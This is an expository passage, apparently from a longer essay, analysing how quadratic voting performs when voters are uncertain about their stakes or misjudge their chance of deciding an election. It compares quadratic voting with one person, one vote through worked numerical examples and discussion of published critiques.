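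They also simulated the election with fully informed voters. Fewer people abstained, and both the Conservatives and Labour lost vote share. In their model, then, ignorance favored those two parties. Anyone who treats quadratic votes as a direct measure of people's stakes also assumes that voters are fully informed.

### Confident error

When a voter is mistaken about whether a proposal would help or hurt her, being unsure at least reduces the number of votes she buys. If she is confident in her mistake, she buys as many votes as a well-informed voter who actually has the stake she imagines. The rising price of votes does little to restrain her, because she compares it with the benefit she expects.

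Suppose a plan would bring nine residents $100 each and cost a tenth resident $100, but the tenth is certain that it would cost her $1,000. If p is 0.01, the nine supporters buy half a vote each, or 4.5 in total. She buys 5 votes and defeats the plan. She pays $25, a hundred times what she would have paid had she known her true stake. Under one person, one vote, she would have lost nine to one.

Quadratic voting magnifies exaggerated beliefs just as it magnifies large stakes. If exaggerations are equally common on both sides, they may roughly cancel in a large group. But a rumor that frightens only a proposal's opponents gives them extra votes with no offset from the other side.

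### When doubt changes the result

If every voter's perceived stake is the same fraction of her true stake, doubt does not change who wins, just as a shared error about p does not. *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* (Goodman and Porter, 2020) makes the same point about voters who all understate their preferences equally.

Unequal doubt can reverse the result. Let supporters have a total stake of F and act on a fraction f of it, and let opponents have a total stake of A and act on a fraction a. The proposal passes if

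fF > aA.

The side with less at stake can win if its voters are sufficiently more certain of their stakes. Suppose the opponents stand to lose twice as much in total as the supporters stand to gain. The supporters are certain of their gain, but each opponent sees a 70% chance that she would lose and a 30% chance that she would gain the same amount, so she votes as if her stake were 40% of its true size. The opponents' perceived total is then 80% of the supporters' total, and the proposal passes.

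Weyl thinks people's errors about p are unlikely to be closely related to their stakes. Goodman and Porter give a reason to doubt that the same is true of errors about the stakes themselves. They observe that people often lack accurate information about how a policy would benefit or harm them, and that they may get such information from groups they belong to. Firms in a trade association may learn exactly what a regulation would cost them, while their customers have no comparable organization. Groups can also mislead their members, who may then be confident but wrong about their stakes.

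Goodman and Porter estimate the loss that unequal effort could cause when voters decide how much a government should spend. If opponents put in twice as much effort per dollar at stake as beneficiaries do, the government provides half of the ideal amount, and the loss is about 50 cents for every dollar it spends. This figure depends on simple assumptions about costs and demand, and Goodman and Porter chose the twofold difference as an illustration. The estimate applies whatever the reason for the difference in effort, including a difference in knowledge.

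### An election that quadratic voting gets wrong

Two invented elections show how ignorance can favor either voting rule. In both, every voter acts on her own beliefs and has the same p.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on a new harbor wall. One hundred dock owners know they would each gain $300. The other 900 residents would each lose $100, because the wall would send floodwater toward their homes. The total gain is $30,000 and the total loss is $90,000, so the town should reject the wall.

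Each of the 900 residents at first thinks the wall is equally likely to save her $100 or cost her $100. Each then receives an independent signal, a piece of evidence that is right 60% of the time. On average, 540 residents get a correct signal and become 60% sure that they would lose. The other 360 get a misleading signal and become 60% sure that they would gain.

| Group | People | True stake each | Perceived stake each | Total perceived stake |
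|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock owners | 100 | $300 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Residents with a correct signal | 540 | −$100 | −$20 | −$10,800 |
| Residents with a misleading signal | 360 | −$100 | $20 | $7,200 |

The residents' perceived stakes add up to $3,600 against the wall, compared with the dock owners' $30,000 in favor, so the wall passes under quadratic voting. If p is 0.01, the count is 186 votes to 54. Under one person, one vote, the 540 residents with correct signals outvote the 100 dock owners and 360 misled residents, and the wall fails.

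Under quadratic voting, doubt weakens the residents' opposition in two ways. Each resident buys a fifth of the votes she would buy if she were certain. Some also buy votes for the wrong side, and these cancel two-thirds of the votes for the right side. Together, these effects cut the residents' opposition to a twenty-fifth of its full strength. Under one person, one vote, the misled residents still cancel some of the others' votes, but a hesitant voter's ballot counts as much as a confident one's.

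Quadratic voting would have approved the wall even if all 900 residents had received correct signals, because at 60% confidence their perceived stakes against it would have totaled only $18,000. It would reject the wall only if the signals were at least about 79% accurate, while one person, one vote would reject it at about 56%.

The majority's success depends on the signals being independent. If all 900 residents relied on the same newspaper report, which was right 60% of the time, they would all be misled 40% of the time. The example also leaves out what residents could infer from each other's evidence. A resident who learned that 540 of her neighbors had unfavorable signals and 360 had favorable ones would be practically certain that the wall would harm her.

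### An election that the majority gets wrong

The second town, also of 1,000 people, votes on a water treatment plant that would be worth $100 to each resident. Four hundred residents know this. The other 600 have heard the same mistaken report and believe they have a 55% chance of losing $100 and a 45% chance of gaining $100.

Each of the 600 has a perceived stake of −$10, so their perceived stakes total $6,000 against the plant. The informed residents' stakes total $40,000 in favor. Under quadratic voting the plant wins, by 200 votes to 30 if p is 0.01. Under one person, one vote it loses by 600 to 400, although nobody would be worse off with it.

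Quadratic voting succeeds here because the mistaken residents are not very sure of themselves. If they believed their chance of losing was more than about 83%, they would buy enough votes to defeat the plant. Under one person, one vote, they would wrongly defeat it as soon as that belief passed 50%.

In both towns, quadratic voting shifts influence toward people who know their stakes. This does harm in the first town, where the dock owners' interests conflict with those of the uncertain majority, but helps in the second, where the informed residents want what the others would want if they knew more. When a group of voters is badly informed, we therefore can't tell which rule will do better without also knowing whether the informed voters have similar interests to the group's and whether the group's own weak opinions tend to be right.

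### Voters who know the total but not their own place in it

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) analyzes a case that resembles the vote on the water plant, except that the voters' beliefs are accurate but incomplete. In a version of the example scaled to 100 workers, a trade reform would bring $200 to each of the 40 workers in one industry. Of the 60 workers in the other industry, 20 would gain $200 each and 40 would lose $200 each. Everyone knows these numbers, but none of the 60 knows whether she would gain or lose.

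Each of the 60 has a one-third chance of gaining and a two-thirds chance of losing, so her perceived stake is about −$67. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40 under one person, one vote, even though 60 workers would have gained from it. This can happen even if voters are rational and unafraid of risk.

Fernandez and Rodrik's example is about majority voting, but it can also serve as a test of quadratic voting. The 40 certain winners stand to gain $8,000 in total, and the other 60 expect to lose $4,000 in total. The reform passes by a margin of $4,000, its true net benefit. No worker in the second industry knows her own stake, yet the total is correct because their beliefs are right on average.

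In the opposite example, 90 of 100 workers expect a small gain from a reform that will harm 70 people. A majority votes for it at first, then discovers the harm and may repeal it. If voters wrongly reject a reform, they do not correct the mistake, because nobody finds out who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that majority voting favors the status quo when people cannot tell who will gain. Quadratic voting would pass both reforms and keep them in a later vote, because in each case the winners gain more in total than the losers lose.

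"Resistance to Reform" connects its argument to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender.

The residents near the harbor wall know less than the workers in this model. They do not know how they would fare as a group, and their perceived stakes average −$4 when the true average is −$100. For quadratic voting to choose the efficient outcome, the sum of perceived stakes must have the same sign as the sum of true stakes. This requires less than every voter knowing her own stake, but it can still fail if a large group is uncertain about something that affects all its members.

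### Risk aversion

The calculations above assume that voters care only about the average amount they expect to gain or lose. Many people are risk averse, meaning that losing $1,000 would hurt them more than gaining $1,000 would help. Economists often model this by assuming that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth.

Suppose that such a voter has $5,000 and is 60% sure that a proposal would bring her $1,000 rather than cost her $1,000. She values its passage at about $100, while a voter who did not mind risk would value it at $200, so she buys half as many votes for it as he would. If she were 60% sure of losing, she would value its defeat at about $305 and buy about 50% more votes against it than he would. At even odds, she would still buy votes against the proposal, as if she expected to lose about $100.

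Risk aversion therefore moves uncertain voters' votes toward the safer outcome, rather than simply making them spend less. The safer outcome is often the status quo, but someone who fears that an old dam will fail may think replacing it is safer. The effect is small when the stake is a small part of a person's wealth. If the voter had $50,000 in wealth, she would value passage at $190 when she leans toward it and defeat at $210 when she leans against it.

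### Dislike of unknown odds

A voter may also be unable to put any probability on gaining. In *Indecision Theory*, Ghirardato and Katz (1999) distinguish risk from ambiguity. A bet on a roulette wheel involves risk but not ambiguity, because the player knows the odds. A bet is ambiguous when she has too little information to be confident of them.

An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the difference between known and unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but both make sense for someone who prefers known odds.

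A voter who follows the standard theory does not mind ambiguity. If she thinks her chance of gaining is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, she buys as many votes as she would at 60%. Ghirardato and Katz instead describe a voter who considers a range of probabilities and judges each action by the worst result in that range.

If a voter has $1,000 to gain or lose and thinks her chance of gaining is between 55% and 65%, her perceived stake ranges from $100 to $300. She acts on the $100 and buys half as many votes as she would at 60%. If the range is 45% to 75%, her perceived stake runs from −$100 to $500. Votes for or against the proposal might then hurt her, so if she judges each purchase as a separate bet, she buys none.

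Dow and Werlang, in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, find a similar pattern among investors. Someone who dislikes unknown odds neither buys an asset nor bets against it over a range of prices, whereas the standard theory predicts that she would do neither at only one price.

The comparison with investors is imperfect because an investor who stays out of the market keeps her money safe, while a voter who abstains may still have to live with the proposal if others pass it. If the voter considers the worst result of the whole election rather than of her own purchase, she acts as if her stake were −$100 and buys votes against the proposal. Her dislike of unknown odds then favors the status quo, as risk aversion does.

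Abstention is easier to explain when both options are ambiguous. A voter might know that one of two possible sites for a clinic is worth $100 more to her, but have no idea which. If the vote is evenly balanced, she has a 50% chance of getting the better site, whichever it is. Buying votes for one site would lower that chance if the other site is better. A voter who judges by the worst case therefore prefers to buy none.

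Ghirardato and Katz (2006), in the published version of *Indecision Theory*, show that a voter who dislikes ambiguity can be strictly better off abstaining when candidates' positions are ambiguous. Bade (2013) notes that research on voters who are uncertain about the facts also finds more abstention among those who dislike ambiguity. Unlike voters who abstain in deference to better-informed neighbors, these voters can have a reason to abstain without believing that anyone else knows more.

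The standard theory of quadratic voting predicts that an attentive voter will almost always buy some votes. The first small fraction of a vote costs almost nothing, so she should buy at least that much unless her perceived stake is exactly zero. But a voter who dislikes ambiguity may not want even a free vote, in which case making the first votes cheaper would not persuade her to buy them.

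## What happens when voters misjudge their chance of deciding the result

A voter who knows what an issue is worth to her still has to judge p, her chance of deciding the result. Since she buys pB/2 votes, where B is her stake, an error about p matters as much as an error about B. She probably knows less about p, because a tenant, for example, can look up her rent to estimate B, but p depends on how many votes everyone else will buy.

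Lalley and Weyl (2017), in *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"*, give a short proof that quadratic voting is efficient. It assumes that all voters act on the same estimate of p, the chance that a vote decides the result, so p does not affect which side wins. If estimates differ, each voter's stake is weighted by that voter's estimate. For example, two people with $100 at stake on opposite sides do not cancel out if one thinks p is 0.01 and the other thinks it is 0.02.

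### When one side expects a closer vote

Goodman and Porter imagine a public project whose beneficiaries believe, on average, that their chance of deciding the result is one in a million, while the taxpayers who would pay for it believe their chance is two in a million. The taxpayers therefore buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake, and they defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its costs. A project that would bring $15 million in benefits and cost $10 million fails by 10 votes to 7.5.

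Voters on the same side can disagree about p without changing that side's vote total, as long as their average estimate, weighted by stakes, stays the same. If a supporter with $900 at stake thinks p is 0.01 and another with $100 at stake thinks it is 0.05, together they buy as many votes as they would if both thought it was 0.014.

Goodman and Porter apply this reasoning to votes on how much a government should provide, and estimate a loss of 50 cents per dollar of public spending. Let r be the number of votes opponents buy per dollar at stake, divided by the number beneficiaries buy per dollar at stake. The two sides' votes balance when one more unit of the public good would bring r times as much benefit as it costs. Goodman and Porter assume that every unit costs the same and that the benefit of a further unit is inversely proportional to the quantity already provided. If the vote leads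 the government to provide Q units, the ideal quantity is rQ.

The government therefore fails to provide (r − 1)Q worthwhile units. The first of them would have been worth (r − 1)c more than it cost, and the last would have only just covered its cost. If the net benefit falls in a straight line between them, the total loss is

½ × (r − 1)c × (r − 1)Q = (r − 1)²/2 × cQ.

The government spends cQ, so the loss per dollar spent is δ²/2, where δ = r − 1.

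For a ratio of two, this gives a loss of 50 cents. For a ratio of three it gives $2, but Goodman and Porter state $1 in their text. The straight-line approximation also overstates the loss, because the benefits they assume fall quickly at first and then more slowly. The exact loss under their assumptions is r ln r − (r − 1).

| Opponents' votes per dollar at stake, relative to beneficiaries' | Loss per dollar spent, by δ²/2 | Exact loss |
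|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| 1.5 times | $0.13 | $0.11 |
| 2 times | $0.50 | $0.39 |
| 3 times | $2.00 | $1.30 |

These are large losses. The method comes from Arnold Harberger, who used it in 1954 to estimate that monopoly wasted about a tenth of one percent of private output. Goodman and Porter claim that small differences in beliefs can cause such losses, but this is true only of absolute differences. The loss depends on the ratio between the two sides' estimates, and two in a million is double one in a million, though both are tiny. If the estimates differed by 10%, the loss would be half a cent per dollar.

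A ratio of two is easy to imagine, since few people have experience that would help them tell one chance in a million from two. But the ratio must also hold between the two sides. Goodman and Porter expect organized interest groups to create this difference by persuading their members that a race is close.

### Payments too small to make

Kaplow and Kominers expect a voter with $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result to round her payment up to $1, when she should pay $0.000025. A voter with the same chance and $100,000 at stake should pay $0.0025. If both round up to $1, each casts one vote, and their votes no longer reflect the tenfold difference in their stakes. The first voter buys 200 times as many votes as she should, and the second buys 20 times as many.

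Voters who round down could in principle make up for those who round up. A million people with $10,000 at stake should cast 5,000 votes in total, so 5,000 of them would have to round up to one vote and the rest round down to none. If a tenth of them round up instead, the group casts 20 times as many votes as it should.

Rounding also affects people who calculate correctly, because a large number of whole votes makes a tie less likely. Kaplow and Kominers suppose that, out of a million voters, a random quarter cast one vote each and the rest follow the theory. Based on estimates from real elections, they set the chance that one vote decides the result at two divided by the 250,000 whole votes, or eight in a million. A calculating voter with $10,000 at stake then buys 0.04 votes, and 750,000 such voters buy 30,000. If a tenth of them had $100,000 at stake, the total would be 57,000, still far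 below 250,000. Kaplow and Kominers conclude that the voters who round would outweigh the others, though they call this a conjecture because they did not solve for the equilibrium.

The calculating voters can still decide the result, because votes on opposite sides cancel. Suppose that 100,000 of the million voters would each gain $100,000 from a proposal. The other 900,000 each have $10,000 at stake and oppose it by 60% to 40%. If a random quarter of all voters round, they oppose the proposal by 135,000 votes to 115,000. If the calculating voters still think p is eight in a million, they favor it by 40,800 votes to 16,200, and it passes, which is the efficient result. If the 900,000 instead opposed it by 65% to 35%, it would fail, although passing it would still be efficient.

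In a more extreme case, also from Kaplow and Kominers, 60% of a million voters have $10,000 each at stake on one side and 40% have $100,000 each at stake on the other. A random 100,000 of them cast one vote each, which gives the majority a lead of about 20,000. A tie is then so unlikely that p is below 10⁻³⁵, and the 900,000 calculating voters together buy far less than one vote. The majority wins, although the minority has almost seven times as much at stake in total.

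This equilibrium is not the only one. The 360,000 calculating voters in the minority could erase the lead for about a third of a cent each. None of them has a reason to spend that much alone, but if they expect each other to buy votes, they also expect a closer result, which gives each of them more reason to buy. An approximate calculation gives another equilibrium in which p is about 1.4 in a million, each of them pays half a cent for 0.07 votes, and their side almost certainly wins. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what voters expect of one another, and the voting rule does not determine those expectations.

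Rounding need not remove all differences in intensity. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that some people might cast two votes for $4 or spend a round $10, which buys about 3.2 votes. If people with larger stakes tend to choose larger round numbers, the result moves toward the efficient one. But voters may think in dollars instead of votes. Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbor might spend $100 to his $10, which buys her only about 3.2 times as many votes. Votes would then grow with the square root of the stake, as they would if perfectly calculating voters faced a cubic price.

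A single vote is more likely to decide the result in a smaller electorate. Kaplow and Kominers cite estimates that a vote had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Other estimates put the chance at one in 89,000 in elections to the House of Representatives and one in 15,000 in state legislative races. At one in 15,000, a voter with $10,000 at stake should buy a third of a vote for 11 cents, and a voter with $30,000 at stake should buy exactly one vote for a dollar. Rounding such amounts does much less damage. But Kaplow and Kominers point out that stakes may also be smaller in smaller contests, which would make the ideal payments tiny again.

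### Who turns out to vote

Lalley and Weyl's model assumes that everyone votes, but Kaplow and Kominers point out that voting takes time and trouble. If a voter has $10,000 at stake and a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, her vote is worth one cent to her under one person, one vote. Under quadratic voting, the chance to buy votes is worth only $0.000025 to her after she pays for them. Neither amount would persuade her to go to the polls if the trip took $10 worth of her time and effort. Kaplow and Kominers infer that people vote mainly out of duty or pride, or so that they can truthfully tell others that they voted.

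In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls that suggested either a close race or a lopsided one, to test whether beliefs about closeness affect turnout. People changed their beliefs in response but still overestimated the probability of a very close election. Their beliefs did not affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between polls and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. The experiments measured only whether people voted, so they do not rule out that people who have already decided to vote would buy more votes in a close race.

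Low turnout does not by itself distort the result. If people's reasons for voting have nothing to do with their stakes, those who vote are a fair sample of everyone. But quadratic voting could change who votes. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that some people would find the calculation stressful and that having to pay could spoil the feeling of doing a civic duty. They present these effects as speculation and do not predict which side would lose more voters.

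Kaplow and Kominers also analyze a theoretical case in which people vote only to influence the result and the effort of voting varies independently of their stakes. Under one person, one vote, someone with twice the stake is about twice as likely to find voting worth the effort, so the result reflects how strongly people feel through turnout alone. Under quadratic voting, the benefit of taking part grows with the square of the stake, so someone with twice the stake is four times as likely to vote. She also buys twice as many votes if she takes part, so people with her stake have eight times as much weight on average. Kaplow and Kominers do not consider this a practical worry, because under the same assumptions almost nobody would vote in a large election.

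Goodman and Porter also argue that quadratic voting worsens the effect of voting costs. In their example, 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal, one person would gain $100, and p is 1/25. If voting takes no effort, the opponents win by 4.04 votes to 2. If voting costs $1, they subtract this from each person's stake. The opponents then have 0.04 votes in total against the supporter's 1.98, so the proposal passes. Goodman and Porter say it would fail under one person, one vote.

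This comparison is mistaken. A voter bears the cost of voting for certain, so she should weigh it against what voting is worth to her, which is much less than her full stake. Under one person, one vote, voting is worth only about 4 cents to each opponent. The opponents would stay home under either rule. The supporter would vote under either rule, because voting is worth about $4 to the supporter before the $1 cost. In this example, voting costs therefore favor concentrated stakes under both rules.

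### Ballots with several contests

If voters followed the theory and paid with money, they could treat each contest on a long ballot separately. Kaplow and Kominers expect voters to set a budget for the whole ballot instead, perhaps $10 or $50. A voter who casts ten votes on each of the first three questions may notice that she owes $300 with seventeen questions left, and sharply reduce her votes. Another may spend her whole budget before she reaches the last questions.

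Such a budget can help votes reflect stakes, since people tend to save money for the questions that matter most to them. But people may spend nothing on contests that do not look close, so an absurd proposal could pass because everyone assumes it will fail. Suppose that 10,000 people oppose such a proposal and ten support it. If the opponents spend nothing and each supporter spends $100, it passes by 100 votes to none. The opponents could have stopped it if each had bought slightly more than a hundredth of a vote, at a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per person.

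If voters foresee the danger, they may spend too much on the absurd proposal and have little left for other questions. Kaplow and Kominers note that either response gives people a reason to fill the ballot with extra proposals.

Voice credits turn this informal budget into a fixed one, so misjudging p on one issue changes a voter's influence on all the others. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and equal stakes in ten proposals. If p is the same for all of them, she should cast 3.2 votes on each. If she mistakenly thinks one vote is three times as likely to decide the first proposal as any of the others, she spends half her credits on it and casts 7.1 votes. She then casts 2.4 votes on each of the other nine, about a quarter fewer than she should.

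### Errors that average out

Weyl had considered mistaken voters before these criticisms appeared. In his misperception model, each voter multiplies the true p by a random factor that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ and is unrelated to the voter's stake. Voters also overestimate p more when it is smaller, but anyone who believes her own purchases would change the odds by at least 50 percentage points judges those odds correctly.

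*On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) cites experiments by Gerber and colleagues as evidence that people substantially overestimate their chance of deciding the result.

If one side clearly has more at stake, random errors average out in a large electorate, and overestimating the chance of deciding the result helps. Moderates who overestimate it buy more votes, so an extremist has to pay more to overturn the result alone.

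Weyl estimates the size of this benefit for an electorate in which a few people have very large stakes. If voters correctly judge their chance of deciding the result, making the electorate 100 times larger cuts inefficiency to about a tenth of its original level. If the perceived chance instead falls only with the cube root of the true chance, so that one in a billion feels like one in a thousand, the same growth cuts inefficiency to about 1/630. Weyl thinks it would take roughly this much exaggeration to explain why someone spends $10 worth of effort on voting in a presidential election that is worth $5,000 to her.

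If the average stake is zero, errors do lasting harm, because the difference between the two sides' total stakes is no larger than the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of stakes. A voter's stake has a variance of s², while her stake multiplied by her error has a variance of s²(1 + σ²). The covariance between the two is s², so the correlation between the true total and the vote total is 1/√(1 + σ²). In a large electorate both totals follow a bell curve, and inefficiency is half of the difference between 1 and this correlation:

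½ − 1/(2√(1 + σ²)).

The result is zero with no errors, about 5% when σ is 50%, 15% when σ is 100%, and close to 50%, the same as a coin toss, when σ is very large.

These errors do not affect one person, one vote, but that system also takes no account of how much each voter has at stake. When the average stake is zero, its inefficiency is ½ − m/(2s), where m is the average size of a stake, counting both gains and losses as positive. Comparing the two formulas shows that quadratic voting does better when σ is smaller than the standard deviation of stake sizes divided by m. This means voters' errors must vary less, relative to their average, than the sizes of their stakes do. If everyone has the same amount at stake, any random error makes quadratic voting worse than one person, one vote.

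Weyl applies the comparison to three distributions of stakes. His working paper presents the resulting thresholds as standard deviations, but by his formula they are variances. The third column gives the standard deviations.

| Distribution of stakes, averaging zero | Inefficiency of one person, one vote | σ at which quadratic voting does equally badly | Figure in Weyl's working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
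| Bell curve | 10% | 76% | 57% |
| Marriage referendum, with stakes spread evenly within limits | 24% | 164% | 270% |
| Marriage referendum, with a few enormous stakes | 43% | about 710% | 5,000% |

The correction makes quadratic voting look more robust in the first case and less robust in the other two. Errors about tiny probabilities can easily be as large as 710%, although Weyl calls the last threshold insanely large. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and about a third of voters are wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction, σ is about 79%, and quadratic voting does slightly worse than one person, one vote when stakes follow a bell curve. If a third of voters are instead wrong by more than a factor of ten, σ is about 1,400% and inefficiency is 46%, which is worse than one person, one vote in all three cases.

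Kaplow and Kominers doubt that voters could estimate their chance of deciding the result even within a factor of ten. If they are right, random errors alone would remove most of the benefit of quadratic voting on evenly balanced issues. On issues where one side clearly has more at stake, the errors would still average out, but only in a much larger electorate.

Weyl also mentions a model in which people overestimate their chance of deciding the result unless they pay for a better estimate. In this model, quadratic voting behaves more like one person, one vote. Quadratic voting still does better if the cost of the estimates is ignored, but one person, one vote may do better once that cost is counted.

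#### Voting for satisfaction

Weyl's expressive model covers people who enjoy supporting their side whether or not they affect the result. The satisfaction a voter gets from each vote is proportional to her stake times a random factor like the one above. In a large electorate, p shrinks almost to nothing but this satisfaction does not, so it determines how many votes people buy. If the average stake is zero, inefficiency follows the same formula as before. If the average stake is not zero, the votes people buy for satisfaction deter extremists, as exaggerated estimates of p do.

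In a second version, voters want to raise their side's share of the total vote, perhaps because the media will report it. One person's effect on that share shrinks as the total grows, so this motive weakens in large groups. When the average stake is zero, Weyl estimates that inefficiency is at most about σ²/(4√N). If σ is 100%, this limit is 0.25% in a town of 10,000 voters.

This model partly answers Kaplow and Kominers, since votes can reflect stakes even if nobody calculates their chance of deciding the result. But it assumes that people get more satisfaction from each vote when they have more at stake. Someone who votes out of duty may feel that every citizen should cast exactly one vote. If most people feel this way, quadratic voting gives much the same results as one person, one vote.

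### The underdog effect

Rational voters can also disagree about p. Lalley and Weyl assume that everyone knows the distribution of stakes, but real voters are usually unsure how many people are on each side. Each voter's own preference is then a small piece of evidence of what others want. Supporters of the side that is likely to lose therefore estimate its support to be somewhat higher than their opponents do, so they expect a closer result and buy more votes per dollar at stake. Economists call this the underdog effect. Weyl illustrates it with the 2012 presidential election, which Republicans expected to be closer than Democrats did.

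Suppose that each supporter of a proposal would gain $400 and each opponent would lose $100. Before considering their own preferences, voters think that every share of supporters from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The proposal should pass if supporters make up more than a fifth of the electorate, because at exactly a fifth their total gain equals the opponents' total loss.

Under quadratic voting, the proposal passes only if supporters make up more than a third of voters. Voters take their own preference as a sign of how others feel, so supporters expect more support than opponents do. Opponents consider a one-third share of supporters twice as likely as supporters do. If the vote would tie at that share, opponents also estimate p, the chance that a vote decides the result, at twice what supporters do, so they buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake. For every three voters, one supporter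 has $400 at stake and two opponents have $200 between them, so the two sides buy the same number of votes and tie.

Quadratic voting therefore wrongly rejects the proposal when its support is between 20% and 33%. One person, one vote wrongly rejects it when support is between 20% and 50%. On Weyl's measure, inefficiency is about 2.6% under quadratic voting and 13% under one person, one vote.

The underdog effect limits itself because it gives extra weight to the side that voters expect to lose. If that side gained so much weight that voters expected it to win, the advantage would pass to its opponents. Quadratic voting's inefficiency therefore stays within 5% in all of Weyl's examples, although one person, one vote does better in some of them. If both the stakes and the uncertainty about their average follow bell curves, the majority always has the larger total stake, so one person, one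 vote is fully efficient in a large electorate, while quadratic voting's inefficiency can reach 2.2%.

In Weyl's calibration to the California marriage referendum, inefficiency is 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under one person, one vote. Most of this gap follows from the assumed dollar values. Given the stakes Lalley and Weyl assigned to gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender voters, banning same-sex marriage would have been efficient only if about 64% of other voters favored the ban. The ban needed the support of only about 52% of them to pass, and about 54% were in favor. One person, one vote therefore produces the inefficient result when their support is between about 52% and 64%, which is where it was likely to fall.

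Weyl has no general proof that the underdog effect is always small. His analysis rests on a conjecture about how large elections behave. He is about 75% confident in this conjecture, and he could solve it only for particular distributions.

### Errors related to stakes

Weyl and his critics mostly disagree about whether errors are related to stakes. His favorable results for voters who misjudge their chance of deciding the result depend on errors being independent of stakes. He considers correlated errors unlikely and does not analyze them further, but grants they would probably do lasting harm. That harm could be worse than the harm from the underdog effect, because voters who are simply mistaken have less reason to correct themselves when the balance shifts.

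Goodman and Porter's example assumes this kind of correlation. If taxpayers think p is twice as high as beneficiaries do, adding more people to both sides leaves the taxpayers' twofold advantage unchanged. Uncertainty about stakes can increase that advantage. If beneficiaries also act on only 40% of their true stake because they are unsure whether they would gain, their votes carry a fifth as much weight as taxpayers' votes per dollar of true stake.

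The rounding that Kaplow and Kominers describe also violates Weyl's assumption, because the errors depend on the size of the stake even if they are equally common on both sides. People who round up to one vote exaggerate small stakes more than large ones, by a factor of 200 for the voter with $10,000 at stake and 20 for the one with $100,000. These errors do not average out, but if everyone makes them, the result is the same as under one person, one vote.

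Rounding does more harm if the two sides settle on different amounts. Kaplow and Kominers imagine religious leaders who tell their followers to spend at least as much on a vote as they put in the weekly collection plate, typically about $10. Suppose that 10,000 followers in an electorate of a million spend $10 each, which buys about 32,000 votes in total. If the other 990,000 people have $10,000 each at stake and buy the ideal 0.005 votes, they cast fewer than 5,000 votes in total, and the followers decide the election. If the others all round up to one vote, the leaders' instruction adds about 22,000 votes to the followers' side, which can change the result only if the margin would otherwise have been about two percentage points or less.

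## Voters who share a goal but differ in what they know

In the town choosing between two sites for a well, the residents share a goal but know different things about the sites. To find the better site, they have to combine what they know.

The classic argument that voting can combine what voters know is the jury theorem, which Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three residents each have a signal about which of two sites is better, and each signal is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one resident. With 101 such residents, it is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each signal were right only 40% of the time, a majority of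 three would be right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters would lower its accuracy further.

McMurray (2013) points out in *Aggregating Information by Voting* that Condorcet's proof assumes everybody votes and all opinions are equally reliable. In real elections, many people abstain, and some voters know far more than others.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose that one of the three residents is a geologist whose signal is right 90% of the time, while her two neighbors are still right 60% of the time. For three voters with accuracies q₁, q₂ and q₃, the majority is right with probability

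q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃,

which here is 79.2%. The town would do better to let the geologist decide alone. Her neighbors correct her in 3.6% of cases, but they wrongly outvote her in 14.4%.

In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for voters with independent signals. A voter with accuracy q should have a weight of

ln(q/(1 − q)),

the logarithm of the odds that she is right. A signal with 90% accuracy favors its site by odds of 9 to 1, and one with 75% accuracy favors its site by 3 to 1. The odds from independent signals multiply, so two people with 75% accuracy who agree exactly balance one person with 90% accuracy who disagrees with them. Votes add instead of multiplying, which is why the weights have to be logarithms. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight at all.

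Only the ratios between the weights matter, and *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) notes that small errors in them do not prevent the best result. With the geologist and her neighbors, any weights that let her outvote the other two combined are good enough. The same paper shows how uninformed people can help if they are allowed to give their votes to others. A geologist with 90% accuracy should have twice as many votes as a surveyor with 75%, so one uninformed resident can produce the right ratio by giving the geologist her vote. Since uninformed residents have no information to waste, they can also vote for one site to cancel out partisans who support the other whatever the evidence.

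Quadratic voting might produce similar weights without any such arrangement. If a voter gains S from the right choice and loses S from the wrong one, her perceived stake is (2q − 1)S, and under the simple formula she buys votes in proportion to that stake. The table compares those votes with the ideal weights for voters with the same S, both scaled so that a voter with 60% accuracy gets 1.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Ideal weight | Votes under the simple formula | One person, one vote |
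|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 5.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 1 |

Voters with weak or moderate evidence receive roughly the ideal weight. Near-certain experts receive too little, because a voter's perceived stake can never exceed her full stake, while the ideal weight has no upper limit.

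Unequal stakes distort the match between votes and evidence more seriously. A farmer who needs five times as much water as anyone else, and whose signal is right 60% of the time, buys five times as many votes as an ordinary resident with the same accuracy. That is more than the geologist, who buys four times as many, although the farmer's evidence is no better than his neighbors'. A large stake is a good reason for extra votes when people want different outcomes, but not when they want the same one, and quadratic voting charges the same price for votes in both situations.

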